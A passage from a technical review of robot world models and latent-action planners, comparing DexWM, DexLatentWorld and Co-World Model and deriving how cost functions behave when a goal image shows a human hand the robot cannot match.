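| DexWM | 72% | 58% | 28% | 83% |
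| DexWM without pretraining | 18% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 16% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Pretraining made most of the difference, but it included both Droid and human video, so the table alone can't show how much the human video contributed. In a separate test on simulated robot recordings, adding human video to Droid reduced the prediction error after four seconds from 1.30 to 0.79.

The simulated grasping test is lenient. It counts a grasp as successful if the wrist is within 20 cm of the object and the hand touches it for about a second. The researchers also helped the planner. They started its search from a motion they had recorded by steering the hand to the counter and closing it, and they added a term for the hand's orientation to the planner's objective.

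All the goal images show the robot. The keypoint network was trained largely on human hands, so it could probably find the fingertips in a photo of a person. The hand term would then pull the robot's fingertips towards the pixels where the person's fingertips were, which would help only if the camera matched and the robot could hold the object in a similar way.

### Separate costs for hands and objects

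DexWM has a term for the hand but none for the objects, which count only as part of the whole embedding. *DexLatentWorld* (Mohan, Huang and Potamias, 2026) drops the image embedding and represents the scene as points in space, with 1,024 points on each hand, each object and the table. Because each point belongs to a hand, an object or the table, the planner can measure the hand and the objects separately.

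The training data come from H2O, a collection of recordings of people handling objects with both hands. It includes three-dimensional models of the hands and objects, and the objects' tracked positions. The researchers retargeted the human motion to eight robot hands by lining up the wrists and calculating finger joints that put the fingertips in the right places. Each movement thus exists in nine versions, one with the human hand and eight with robot hands, and the object follows the same path in all of them.

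One network looks at the scene at two moments 0.2 seconds apart and produces a latent action of 32 numbers. A second takes the current points and five latent actions, and predicts how far each point will have moved at five moments over the next second. Neither needs motor commands. The two networks train together on

$$L = L_{\text{disp}} + 0.15\, L_{\text{con}} .$$

The first loss is the error in the predicted movements, weighted towards points that actually move, because the motionless table would otherwise dominate it. The second aligns the latent actions across bodies. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the codes for one movement made by two different hands, their contribution is

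$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_a, z_b)/0.1}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(z_a, z_c)/0.1}} ,$$

where $c$ runs over $b$ and the codes of unrelated movements in the same batch.

Unlike in time-contrastive training, the body is exactly what differs within a positive pair, so any trace of it in the code tends to raise the loss. (VILA's view-invariant latent actions apply the same idea to cameras.)

Mohan and colleagues measured how much information about the body remained in the latent actions by training a simple classifier to identify which of 11 robot hands had made a movement. The classifier was right 26.6% of the time from the latent actions and 85.3% of the time from the network's scene features, compared with 9.1% by chance. The latent actions therefore still contain some information about the body, but much less than the scene features do. The predictor doesn't need that information in the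 latent actions because it also receives the points of the hand that is about to move. Latent actions from one hand predicted another hand's movements about as well as the second hand's own latent actions did, including for three hands absent from training.

The alignment depends on the retargeting, which determines which movements count as the same. If a retargeted finger hovers beside the cup or passes through it, training still treats the original and retargeted movements as equivalent. Mohan and colleagues list such faulty contacts among the system's limitations.

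### Which term each task needs

To plan, the system uses the cross-entropy method to search for a sequence of five latent actions that minimizes a task-specific objective. It then fits a model of the robot's hand to the predicted hand points to get the wrist position and finger joints.

| Task | What the cost says about the hand | What it says about objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Distance to the goal hand, with fingers counting double | Penalty for moving the rest of the scene |
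| Grasp | The same distance, after first aiming 20 cm above the goal | Nothing |
| Place | A weaker distance to the goal hand, and a term that keeps hand and object together | Distance to the goal object |
| Stack or carry with a gripper | Nothing | Distance to the goal object |
| All tasks on a real arm | Distance to the goal hand, with fingers counting double | Nothing |

For placing, the object term takes each predicted point $p$ on the object, finds the nearest point $q$ on the goal object and adds up the distances:

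$$d_{\text{object}} = \sum_{p \in O} \min_{q \in O_g} \|p - q\| .$$

The planner doesn't need to match individual points on the mug to points in the goal. But a mug facing the wrong way scores only slightly worse than a correct one, because most of its points still lie on the goal mug.

An object term can't specify every task. When a robot has just grasped a cup, the cup is still where it was at the start, so an object-only cost would be zero before the robot had moved. A grasping goal therefore needs some information about the hand. An object-only goal is reasonable for placing, because the hand matters only for getting the object to its destination.

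Mohan and colleagues tested object-only costs with a simulated gripper that the model had never seen. After a preset motion grasped the object, the planner stacked a cube and carried a milk carton in all ten trials of each task. PointWorld, an earlier three-dimensional world model, also succeeded every time with the same cost, so these tasks are probably easy once the gripper holds the object. In another test, the robot had to get its gripper behind a puck before pushing it, and it succeeded in 5 of 10 trials.

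To compare their model with DexWM, the researchers used the same simulated tasks and camera view. They first fine-tuned their model on 84 eight-second clips of random movement in other kitchens.

| Method | Reach | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexWM, as reported by its developers | 72% | 58% | 28% |
| DexLatentWorld | 90% | 92% | 60% |

DexLatentWorld did much better than DexWM on all three tasks and evaluated only 256 candidate plans per step, compared with DexWM's 5,120. But the two systems differ in so many ways that the results don't show which difference mattered. DexLatentWorld uses depth data and a different cost function for each task, and its grasps pass through a point above the object.

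The shared latent actions probably explain little of the gain in planning. In a separate test with 20 trials per task, Mohan and colleagues searched over the robot's own commands and had a small network translate them into latent actions. The robot succeeded in 100% of reaching trials, 85% of grasping trials and 60% of placing trials, compared with 100%, 90% and 60% when it searched over latent actions directly. Latent actions are mainly useful because they let the model plan for a hand for which it has no recorded commands.

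In the real-arm test, the model controlled a Sharpa Wave hand it had not been trained on, without any fine-tuning, and succeeded in 43 of 50 trials (86%). It pushed a tissue box in all ten trials, pushed an egg carton in nine, grasped a bottle in nine, grasped a scarf in eight, and lifted a cup in seven.

However, these goals came from the robot itself. Someone manually posed the arm and hand, then recorded the joint positions and depth images. The planner compared only points on the hand with the goal, even for the pushing tasks. It moved the hand to its recorded pose, and the box reached the right place because it had started from a consistent position. If the box had started 10 cm further to the side, the planner could have matched the goal perfectly without touching the box.

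The goals in the comparison with DexWM also showed the robot. A segmentation program looked for a "robot hand" in the goal image, and another program worked out the joint angles that best fitted what it found. Using a picture of a person as the goal would also require retargeting the human hand to the robot's before planning. The researchers already do this for their training data but did not test it on goals.

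### Aligning actions without matched pairs

DexLatentWorld can align its latent actions because retargeting supplies matched movements. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026) tried to learn shared latent actions without matched movements. Their system, LAC-WM, trains on human video and on recordings of a two-armed humanoid and a Franka arm. The latent action for each change has to help one network predict the next V-JEPA 2 embedding and let another recover the recorded hand or gripper motion.

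When Huang and colleagues plotted 7,000 of these codes, those for the three bodies overlapped. When training left out the recorded motion, the codes split into two groups, one for the human and the humanoid, both filmed from the head, and one for the Franka arm, filmed from outside. The researchers suspect that these codes had picked up the camera's view. Codes computed only from the recorded motions also separated by dataset, so neither source of information was enough on its own. Such plots are rough evidence because they reduce many dimensions to two, but the planning results agree with them. On dexterous tasks, LAC-WM performed up to 46.7% better than a model that received the recorded motions directly.

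A new robot still needs its own training recordings with commands, from which a small network learns to translate the commands into codes.

### Matching actions by what they do to objects

Movements that look alike can have different effects on an object. The same effect can also take different movements: a person may drag a book across a table with one finger, while a gripper has to hold it by the edge. *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches actions by how they move the objects. It is the only one of these systems that takes its goal from a person, given as a single human video.

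Co-World Model trains on 1,119 pairs of recordings. In each pair, a person and a robot do the same kind of task at different speeds. A tracking program marks the objects in every frame. An encoder computes a shared state $s$ from the image features inside these marks and the objects' positions relative to each other. Everything about the body goes into a private state, which for the robot includes its joint positions. Two more encoders turn the motion of the human wrist and fingers, or of the robot's gripper, into a latent action $u$.

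A single network $D$ predicts the next shared state for both bodies. If $Q$ reads the arrangement of the objects from a shared state, the predicted effect of an action is

$$\delta(s, u) = Q(D(s,u)) - Q(s) .$$

Training $D$ on both kinds of recording isn't enough to make the actions comparable. The network sees human actions only in human scenes and robot actions only in robot scenes, so it could recognise which is which and learn separate rules for the two. The effect-swap loss prevents this by trying both actions in both scenes. For a human action $u^h$ and a robot action $u^r$ from corresponding moments,

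$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{s \in \{s^h,\, s^r\}} \|\delta(s, u^h) - \delta(s, u^r)\|^2 .$$

But a network can make this loss zero by ignoring the action altogether. The second loss, the action-sensitivity margin, rules that out. It takes another robot action from a similar situation in which the objects moved differently. Let $d_+$ be the error in predicting the next arrangement from the correct action, and $d_-$ the error when the network receives the other action instead. Then

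$$L_{\text{sens}} = \max(0,\; m + d_+ - d_-) ,$$

so the wrong action has to give a clearly worse prediction, by at least the margin $m$.

Suppose a person and a robot each push a cup 4 cm to the right, and another robot action pushes a similar cup 4 cm to the left. The table shows how far to the right three hypothetical networks predict the cup will move in the human's scene, with a margin of 10.

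| Network | Human's action | Robot's action | Other action | Swap loss | Sensitivity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has separate rules for each body | 4 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 16 | 0 |
| Ignores the action | 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm | 0 | 10 |
| Predicts the effects correctly | 4 cm | 4 cm | −4 cm | 0 | 0 |

Each loss penalizes a failure that the other does not. Li and colleagues confirmed this by training the system with and without the losses. They then reset a simulator to the same state before each action so they could compare actual effects rather than predicted ones.

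| Losses used | Human action had the intended effect | Different actions told apart | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.2% | 12.5% | 39.4% |
| Effect swap | 78.6% | 15.3% | 51.7% |
| Action sensitivity | 46.8% | 71.2% | 47.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 74.6% | 64.2% |

Early in training, another loss pulls the codes of corresponding actions together, as in DexLatentWorld. This loss is then phased out, so a human action and a robot action can end up with different codes as long as they have the same effect.

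### Keeping plans close to what the robot has done

A planner that searches over latent actions can pick a code that stands for something only a person can do. To discourage this, Li and colleagues fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the codes from successful recordings and weight each one by how often the robot used it. The result is the action-support density $p(u)$. The planner pays

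$$J_{\text{den}} = -\sum_t \log p(u_t) ,$$

which is high for codes far from anything the robot has done. Removing the density lowered success from 64.2% to 51.4%, and the researchers report that the planner then exploited commands the robot could not carry out.

The density is the same in every situation, so a long reach to the left may get a low penalty because it is common in the recordings, even if a cupboard door is now in the way. Li and colleagues say explicitly that the density doesn't measure whether an action is feasible in the current state.

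The rest of the cost concerns the objects, the person's movements and the smoothness of the commands. At each step, the system compares how the objects have moved so far with the human video, to find out how far the robot has got. It sets the goal from the change that remains:

$$r_{\text{goal}} = r^{\text{robot}}_{\text{now}} + \big(r^{\text{human}}_{\text{end}} - r^{\text{human}}_{\text{matched}}\big) ,$$

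where $r$ is the arrangement of the objects. Another term compares the objects' predicted path with their path in the video. The human's own latent actions, corrected by a network that knows the robot's state, provide a starting point for the search, and the planner pays for straying from them.

The hand doesn't appear in $r$, so its shape doesn't affect the distance from the goal. But the formula has a weakness, because it copies a change rather than a final arrangement. If the person's cup started 30 cm from the plate and the robot's starts 35 cm away, the same change leaves the robot's cup 5 cm short.

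### Results with human videos as goals

Li and colleagues evaluated the system on 30 simulated LIBERO tasks with 120 human videos not used in training. They also ran 75 trials on each of two real arms with many-jointed hands. Every method in the table received the same human videos.

| Method | Simulation | Real arm A | Real arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retarget the hand's motion directly | 8.3% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
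| Phantom (redrawn videos) | 22.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Co-World Model with only the final goal | 24.7% | not tested | not tested |
| UniSkill (a policy guided by skill codes) | 41.9% | 34.7% | 30.7% |
| Same planner, world model without the shared training | 45.8% | 37.3% | 33.3% |
| Co-World Model | 64.2% | 66.7% | 61.3% |

The 24.7% figure is the most relevant to goal images. In this version, the planner had the same trained world model but was given only the final arrangement of the objects, which is about as much as a photo of the finished task would show. Its ability to model the effects of actions was nearly intact, with human actions having the intended effect 79.4% of the time. It failed because it no longer had the steps in between. Assran and colleagues addressed the same problem by giving their planner intermediate images.

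Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* that a final state is a limited instruction because it leaves out the conditions for reaching it. A robot can move a bowl into a drawer only if its grasp holds and the drawer is open, and a robot given only the end state has to discover these conditions for itself. Leaving the hand out of the goal makes this harder, because a visible hand at least suggests where to grasp the object.

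No method in the comparison planned towards the last frame of the human video using an ordinary latent distance, the kind of cost function V-JEPA 2-AC uses. The experiments therefore show that Co-World Model can follow a human video, but not how much better an object-only cost function is than a latent distance. No experiment changed the camera while keeping the body the same.

Other tests support the split into shared and private states. Removing the private state lowered success to 49.6%, slightly below the rate without the action-support density. Li and colleagues explain that the shared state then also had to carry the information about the body. Matching the robot's progress to the video by objects instead of elapsed time helped most when the person paused, raising success from 40.1% to 60.9%.

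Of the 54 failures on the real arms, 14 were slips or missed contacts. The tracker lost an object in nine, and the planner found no feasible plan in another eight. The system was also much weaker outside ordinary tabletop tasks. On ManiSkill, another set of simulated tasks, it succeeded in 81% of pick-and-place trials but only 10% of trials that required plugging in a charger.

### What the systems need besides video

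DexWM, DexLatentWorld and Co-World Model share two design choices. None relies only on the distance between whole-image embeddings. All three describe actions by movement in space, which people and robots have in common, and leave the joint commands to a component built for the particular robot. To do this, each needs information that ordinary video doesn't contain.

| System | Body shown in the goal | Needed for training | Needed to set a goal |
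|---|---|---|---|
| DexWM | Robot | Positions of hand points and the camera in every frame | An image of the robot at the goal |
| DexLatentWorld | Robot | 3D models of hands and objects, tracked object positions | Depth data showing the robot's hand at the goal |
| Co-World Model | Person | Paired human and robot recordings, object and hand tracking, robot commands | A human video in which the tracker can follow the objects |

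The systems that separate objects from bodies more completely also trained on less human data. DexWM had 829 hours of human video because headsets can record hand positions automatically. DexLatentWorld trained on 76 recordings with detailed 3D models, and Co-World Model trained on 1,119 pairs of human and robot recordings. Pairs take a lot of work to collect because someone has to produce a robot recording for each human one. However, Co-World Model still succeeded in 57.1% of simulated trials when trained on all the human video and a quarter of the robot data.

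## What a planner attempts when its body cannot match the goal

When a goal image shows a human hand, a planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC can't bring the latent distance to zero.

When a planner's body cannot match the goal, its cost formula largely determines what it does instead. The results below are derived from that formula, except where a named study measured them, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

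### The nearest reachable state

Let $R$ be the embeddings of all states the robot can bring about, and $z_g$ the embedding of the goal image. With a perfect world model and unlimited search, the planner ends at

$$z^\star = \arg\min_{z \in R} \|z - z_g\|, \qquad \rho = \|z^\star - z_g\| .$$

The search runs the same way whether or not the residual distance $\rho$ is zero. The cross-entropy method keeps the ten best-scoring candidates even if all 800 score badly, so the planner never reports that a goal is impossible, but goes to $z^\star$ and stays there.

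In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) interpret the squared latent distance statistically. Up to a constant, it is the negative log-likelihood of the goal under a bell-shaped distribution centred on the predicted outcome, with a spread fixed by hand. Minimising the distance therefore selects the action that makes the goal most likely, even if the goal is very improbable under every action.

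A planner searches only the outcomes that its world model predicts within the planning horizon, and the one nearest the goal can be a poor substitute for it. Hu and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent facing a wall with two doors. The goal lay just behind the wall, between the doors. In each episode one door was blocked, but both looked the same, so a plan aimed at a door could end on either side of the wall. The latent distance compares the goal with the average of those two outcomes, and stopping in front of the wall, directly opposite the goal, scored better than that average. DINO-WM, an existing planner that uses latent distance, reached the goal in 19 of 50 episodes. In 24 of its 31 failures, it ended against the wall opposite the goal.

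World-model errors cause the opposite problem, because the model may predict outcomes the robot can't produce. An impossible goal leaves some cost that no real action can remove, so a longer search has more chances to find an action that reduces it only in the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in a navigation task with a different cost. Tripling the rounds of search raised the path error from 1.12 to 1.31, because the search had moved to actions unlike those in the training data. Penalizing unusual actions lowered the error to 1.08.

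### Differences that stay the same

To see which state is nearest, suppose that the embedding has separate features for the object, $o$, and for the body, $b$. The cost is then

$$C = \|o - o_g\|^2 + w\,\|b - b_g\|^2 ,$$

where the body weight $w$ says how much the body counts relative to the object.

Only some body features can change. For a similar reason, *XEWorld* (2026), a study of how well world models handle unfamiliar robots, measures two distances between robots. The appearance distance compares image features of the robots, and the kinematic distance compares the regions of space they can reach.

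No action can change a gripper's metal into the skin of the hand in the goal photo. If this difference has size $c$, it adds $wc^2$ to the cost of every action, so the ranking of the actions stays the same and the planner chooses as it would if the hand were metal. The same is true of L1 distance and any other cost that increases with the sum of the differences.

Deciding when to stop is harder, because the robot may never meet a fixed success threshold, as with XIRL's averaged goal. A relative rule avoids this problem. On a real arm, Mohan and colleagues' planner compares its sampled plans with standing still, so the robot can stay put when no plan looks better. A constant mismatch with the goal cancels out of that comparison, but the robot also stays put when it is stuck rather than finished.

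An absolute threshold can at least detect some impossible goals. Hu and colleagues' planner adds noise to the goal embedding and measures how well the predictor can remove it, given the current scene and a candidate action. The noise is easier to remove if the goal is a likely result of that action. In one test, the goal image showed an object that was missing from the scene. Every candidate action's score stayed above the stopping threshold in all ten trials, and the arm did not move. Hu and colleagues did not test goal images showing a human hand. If the predictor were trained only on robots, the scores for any such image might stay above the threshold, and the robot would then stand still even when it could do the task.

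A fixed difference also matters when the distance serves as a reward. Sermanet and colleagues used a squared term plus a square-root term, and the square root was there to keep the reward steep near the target. Let $x$ be the distance the robot can still remove and $c$ the distance it can't. Then

$$R = -\alpha(x^2 + c^2) - \beta\sqrt{\gamma + x^2 + c^2}, \qquad -\frac{dR}{dx} = 2\alpha x + \frac{\beta x}{\sqrt{\gamma + x^2 + c^2}} .$$

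The derivative is the reward gained per unit of progress. The table uses $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.001$.

| Removable distance $x$ | Slope with $c = 0$ | Slope with $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The fixed difference hardly matters when the robot is far from the target, while close to the target the robot gains only a quarter or a tenth as much reward for the same improvement. The best behaviour is unchanged, but a robot learning by trial and error has to detect it from much smaller differences in reward.

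Prediction errors can also change how the planner ranks actions. If the world model's prediction of the body features is off by $\epsilon$, the squared term becomes $(c + \epsilon)^2$, which contains $2c\epsilon$. With $c = 1$ and errors of up to ±0.05, the cost can vary by 0.2 between actions that should have equal cost. Without the fixed difference $c$, the same errors change the cost by at most 0.0025.

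The difference in material is also not quite constant in an encoder that divides the image into cells. Suppose the hand and the gripper each cover $n$ cells. Let $m_{sm}$ be the distance between a skin cell and a metal cell, $m_{st}$ between skin and table, and $m_{mt}$ between metal and table.

| Where the gripper is | Cost from the body |
|---|---|
| Where the photo shows the hand | $n\,m_{sm}$ |
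| Elsewhere in the picture | $n\,(m_{st} + m_{mt})$ |
| Out of the picture | $n\,m_{st}$ |

If the goal image shows a human hand, the planner will probably move the gripper to the hand's position if metal is closer to skin in the embedding than the table is, and out of the picture if the table is closer. Nobody seems to have measured which is closer for V-JEPA 2.

### Posture the robot can copy

Other body features can change without affecting the object. For example, a gripper that has finished pushing a box can still tilt or open. The cost function then splits into two independent problems, and the planner solves both by putting the object where the photo shows it and bringing the gripper as close as possible to the pose of the hand.

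Copying the person's posture doesn't help the user, but it is usually harmless. V-JEPA 2-AC controls only the gripper, so it has little posture to copy. An arm with a spare joint might also raise its elbow to the height of the person's, which takes some extra time. If the object and the posture are equally far from the goal, the planner weights them equally, and a single limit on step length covers both, the object advances about 71% as far per step as it would if the planner were matching the object alone.

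Copying the posture is often easier than moving the object. HOLD's robot put its arm where the goal image showed it and ignored the puck. At that point the body term is near zero, and going back for the puck would raise the body term before the object term could fall. Posture and object position are independent in the final state but not during the motion, so a planner that needs an improvement at every step can get stuck after matching the posture.

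### When the body and the object move together

The harder conflict arises when the robot can't match the body without moving the object. Suppose an object starts 30 cm from the near edge of a table, and the robot has to push it towards that edge. The goal photo shows the object 10 cm from the edge and the person's wrist 16 cm from it, because the person pushed with outstretched fingers. The robot's gripper is shorter, so while it pushes, its wrist is always 2 cm farther from the edge than the object.

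With the object at $x$, the robot's wrist is at $x + 2$, so the wrist matches the photo when $x = 14$. The squared cost is

$$C(x) = (x - 10)^2 + w\,(x - 14)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the position where the planner stops pushing:

$$x^\star = \frac{10 + 14w}{1 + w} .$$

With $w = 0.25$ the object stops at 10.8 cm, and with $w = 1$ it stops at 12 cm. The remaining cost is $16w/(1+w)$, which is 3.2 in the first case and 8 in the second. Any body weight above zero leaves the object short of its goal position. An error of 0.8 cm may not matter for a cup on a table, but it would keep a peg out of its hole.

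With L1 distance the cost is

$$C(x) = |x - 10| + w\,|x - 14| .$$

Between 10 and 14 cm, each centimetre of pushing lowers the object term by 1 and raises the body term by $w$. If $w$ is below 1, the planner pushes the object to 10 cm. If $w$ is above 1, it stops at 14 cm. If $w$ is 1, the two terms have the same sum at every position from 10 to 14 cm.

A planner that minimizes squared distance moves toward a weighted mean of the positions that would match each feature, so every feature has some influence. One that minimizes L1 distance moves toward a weighted median, which mismatched features can't shift as long as most of the weight lies on the correct position. For a goal photo with a hand in it, L1 is therefore safer when the object's features carry more weight than the body's, and worse when they don't.

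Terver and colleagues found L2 better, as did Hu and colleagues, but both used goals showing a body that matched the robot's. Their tests therefore don't show how the two distances respond to a mismatch.

### Letting go

The conflict exists only while the gripper is touching the object. The robot could push the object to 10 cm, let go and draw its wrist back to 16 cm, which would match both positions in the photo. If the robot starts from the compromise for $w = 1$, the squared costs are as follows.

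| State | Object | Wrist | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 12 cm | 14 cm | 8 |
| Push the object into place | 10 cm | 12 cm | 16 |
| Then draw back | 10 cm | 16 cm | 0 |
| Draw back from the compromise instead | 12 cm | 16 cm | 4 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead can find the push followed by the withdrawal. For a one-step planner, pushing doubles the cost and drawing back halves it, so it draws back and leaves the object at 12 cm. To move the object after that, the gripper would have to return to it, which raises the cost from 4 to 8 before any pushing begins.

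A one-step planner that moves in very small steps lets go even earlier. It stops pushing as soon as a small withdrawal lowers the cost more than a small push does. With squared distance, this happens at

$$x = \frac{10 + 28w}{1 + 2w} .$$

With L1 distance, the planner keeps pushing the object until it reaches 10 cm only if $w$ is below 0.5. The table compares this planner with one whose gripper can't let go. A planner with a long enough horizon would leave the object at 10 cm in every row.

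| Body weight $w$ | Squared, can't let go | L1, can't let go | Squared, small single steps | L1, small single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.8 cm | 10 cm | 11.3 cm | 10 cm |
| 0.75 | 11.7 cm | 10 cm | 12.4 cm | 14 cm |
| 1 | 12 cm | 10 to 14 cm | 12.7 cm | 14 cm |
| 2 | 12.7 cm | 14 cm | 13.2 cm | 14 cm |

A short-sighted planner that can let go therefore does worse in several rows than one that cannot, and better in none. Larger steps can help. With L1 and $w = 0.75$, a planner that can push the object from 14 to 10 cm in one action will do so, because this lowers the cost from 4 to 3, and will then draw back.

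Short-sighted planners have the same weakness even when the bodies match, as in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's tests with a ball behind a wall. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) describes a control problem in which the planner never moves, although every prediction is exact and each short search finds the best possible answer. The same planner reaches the goal when given a series of nearby targets along a feasible route. Assran and colleagues used three goal pictures in this way for pick-and-place tasks.

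The example leaves out contact. In the photo, the person's fingertips touch the object, while the robot's gripper ends up 4 cm away from it. With an encoder that registers contact, letting go would add another difference from the photo. If the robot is holding a cup and the photo shows a hand still holding one, that difference could be large enough to stop the planner from releasing it.

A user could avoid this by taking the photo after withdrawing the hand, though the robot's view would then match the goal best with the gripper out of the picture. A planner with a long horizon would finish the task before moving the gripper away, but one with a short horizon might move it away first.

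### Why real embeddings are harder

Real embeddings don't come with separate object and body features. One number might register something pale in the middle of the table, which could be a white cup or a pale hand. Write $\Delta_o$ and $\Delta_b$ for the differences from the goal in object and body. Mixed features add a cross term to the squared distance:

$$C = \Delta_o^2 + w\,\Delta_b^2 + 2\kappa\,\Delta_o \Delta_b .$$

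If the body difference is fixed at $c$, the minimum moves from $\Delta_o = 0$ to $\Delta_o = -\kappa c$. With $\kappa = 0.25$ and $c = 4$, the planner leaves the object one unit from its goal position. So even a difference that is the same for every action, such as that between skin and metal, can affect the outcome.

Mixing may also mean that each of V-JEPA 2's 360,000 numbers is closest to its goal value at a slightly different object position. The median of those positions would then probably shift gradually as the body takes up more of the image, instead of jumping from 10 to 14 cm as in the L1 example.

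The body weight in such an embedding depends on how many cells the body covers and how strongly the encoder responds to it, so nobody chooses it, either. A hand and forearm usually take up more of a photo than a cup does. As a rough guide, in the point-based scenes of Mohan and colleagues, 74% of the points that move by more than 5 mm belong to hands and 26% to objects. If a squared distance counted each of those points equally, $w$ would be about 2.8, and the object in the example would stop at 13 cm. With L1, it would stop at 14 cm.

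Designers can choose how much weight the cost gives to the body only if the cost has separate terms, as in the systems of Mohan and colleagues and Li and colleagues. DexWM's keypoint term increases that weight, which makes sense because its goals show a robot, but would worsen the conflict with a goal that shows a human.

The effective weight can also change along the way. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions in an arena. The two correlate fairly well (0.67) below 20 units, but only weakly (0.18) between 20 and 40.

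| True distance | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

A position 300 units away can score slightly better than one 80 units away. If the object's part of an embedding flattens out like this, moving a distant object closer barely lowers the cost. Even a small weight on the body's part can then make the planner try to match the body first.

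### Comparing the derivation with experiments

No published experiment appears to have given a latent-distance planner an unedited goal image containing a human hand and measured what the robot did. *EgoExo-WM* (2026) plans movements by their squared latent distance to a goal image, but both the body in the image and the body it plans for are human. A direct test would keep the camera and final object position fixed and vary only the body in the goal image. If the derivation is correct, the object would end up displaced towards the place where the robot's wrist matches the person's, and the displacement would be larger when the hand fills more of the image.

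In older work by Sermanet and colleagues, a robot used a video of someone pouring liquid to learn to pour beads. If the change of material had added the same amount to every frame's distance, the ranking of attempts would not have changed, as derived above. But the beads were orange, so a fuller cup also showed more of the wrong colour, and an embedding that weighted colour heavily would have penalised successful pouring. The robot still learned, so either the amount in the cup counted for more than the colour of the beads, or training had largely removed colour from the embedding. The training videos included robots handling beads, which may have helped.

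In the pose experiments, the robot lowered its torso when a person crouched, as if copying the posture. A decoder read the joint positions directly from the embedding, without any search for the closest pose the robot's body allowed. The result shows that the embedding placed the two poses near each other, but a planner might still have found a different pose with a smaller latent distance.

Hu and colleagues provide better evidence that unattainable details in a goal make a planner less successful. They compared goal images with written instructions, which their system turns into goal embeddings by sampling from its own predictor. On a real arm, the system succeeded in 85 of 100 trials with images and 94 with instructions. They explain that the sampled goal is a state the model predicts can be reached from the current scene, while an image also includes details the planner can't act on in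 time. These images showed the robot's own body, so showing a human hand instead would add to the details the planner can't match.

*Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* makes a similar comparison using a system that converts a target's coordinates into a goal embedding. One version does this without using the current scene, so it may produce an embedding that matches no reachable state. The paper reports no drop in success from this in two tasks where the target determines the position of everything that moves. In a cube task where the target doesn't determine the arm's position, success fell by up to 10 percentage points.

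The closest test with a real human goal is in *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers who studied the two doors. They trained a network that generates robot actions together with the expected motion of the objects. They tested it on a real Franka arm, giving it a single human video of each task, none of which it had practised. When the goal was the last frame of the video, the robot succeeded in 22 of 40 trials. When the system instead extracted the paths of the objects, the points where the person held them and their final arrangement, it succeeded in 36.

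The demonstrator's body could explain the gap, but there are other possible causes. The extracted description contains the whole path of each object, while the last frame shows only the end. The network also did badly with goal images in simulation, where the demonstrations came from robots. On new tasks, it completed none of 90 episodes with a goal image, compared with 49 when it received only the objects' final coordinates. Much of its difficulty may therefore have come from working out positions from an image, regardless of which body the image showed.

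A policy can also learn to use goal photos with human hands in them. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on 14,618 hours of robot data and 45,938 hours of first-person human video, then trained it further on robot demonstrations of particular tasks. Its goal photos showed human hands next to the finished arrangement. With the policy's weights unchanged, the robot put a brown notebook in the leftmost or rightmost slot of a rack, depending on the photo. It also put a lid on a mug and carried the mug to the monitor or the file rack, whichever the photo showed.

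These are selected examples without success rates, but they show that a hand in the goal image need not prevent a robot from placing objects correctly. However, the policy outputs actions directly and had learned from both bodies, so training could teach it which parts of a goal to reproduce. A planner that minimises the distance to a frozen embedding has no such training, so every difference the encoder captures still counts toward that distance.

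## Human motions the robot cannot follow

A policy can learn that a hand in a photo stands for its own gripper, but it can't learn to do everything the hand does. A person slides their fingers under a plate to lift it, or holds a jar with one hand and unscrews the lid with the other. A single arm with a two-finger gripper has to do these tasks another way. Redrawing the person as a robot doesn't help if the robot can't make the motion. Most experiments on this problem train policies, so they apply to latent planners only by analogy.

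### One object state, two correct actions

Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, studied cotraining, which means training one policy on human and robot recordings together. They argue that such a policy can't treat the two bodies as interchangeable. Suppose an encoder $f$ gives a person's view $o_h$ and a robot's view $o_r$ of the same mug the same embedding $z$. If a shared, deterministic decoder $g$ turns embeddings into actions, then

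$$f(o_h) = f(o_r) = z \;\Rightarrow\; g(z) = a_h = a_r .$$

The person may grasp the mug from the side while the gripper has to come from above. No $g$ can output both approaches. If training minimised squared error on equal numbers of each, $g$ would output their average, a 45-degree approach that may suit neither body. Li and colleagues conclude that each body needs some network weights of its own.

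The argument rules out only a perfectly invariant encoder combined with a fully shared, deterministic decoder. Real images show either a hand or a gripper, so a shared network could tell the bodies apart and choose actions suited to each. A policy that samples its actions, as the paper's does, could also learn both grasps without averaging them, though it might then pick the wrong one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much of the network the bodies should share.

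Earlier cotraining studies mostly used recordings of people who deliberately moved like robots. Li and colleagues wanted natural motion, so they took 532 cooking videos from EgoExo4D, a public collection that shows each person from a head camera and several outside cameras. Combining the views gave them 28 hours of accurate three-dimensional positions for the right hand. They also recorded 3,000 robot demonstrations of six tasks, such as stacking bowls, shelving a book and pouring beads. Each task had ten training environments with different objects and tablecloths.

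The policy uses the same image encoder and transformer for both bodies, but separate small networks to read in and write out each body's actions. It keeps every image patch instead of compressing the image into one vector. Each training batch contains equal numbers of robot and human samples, which stops the larger human dataset from dominating.

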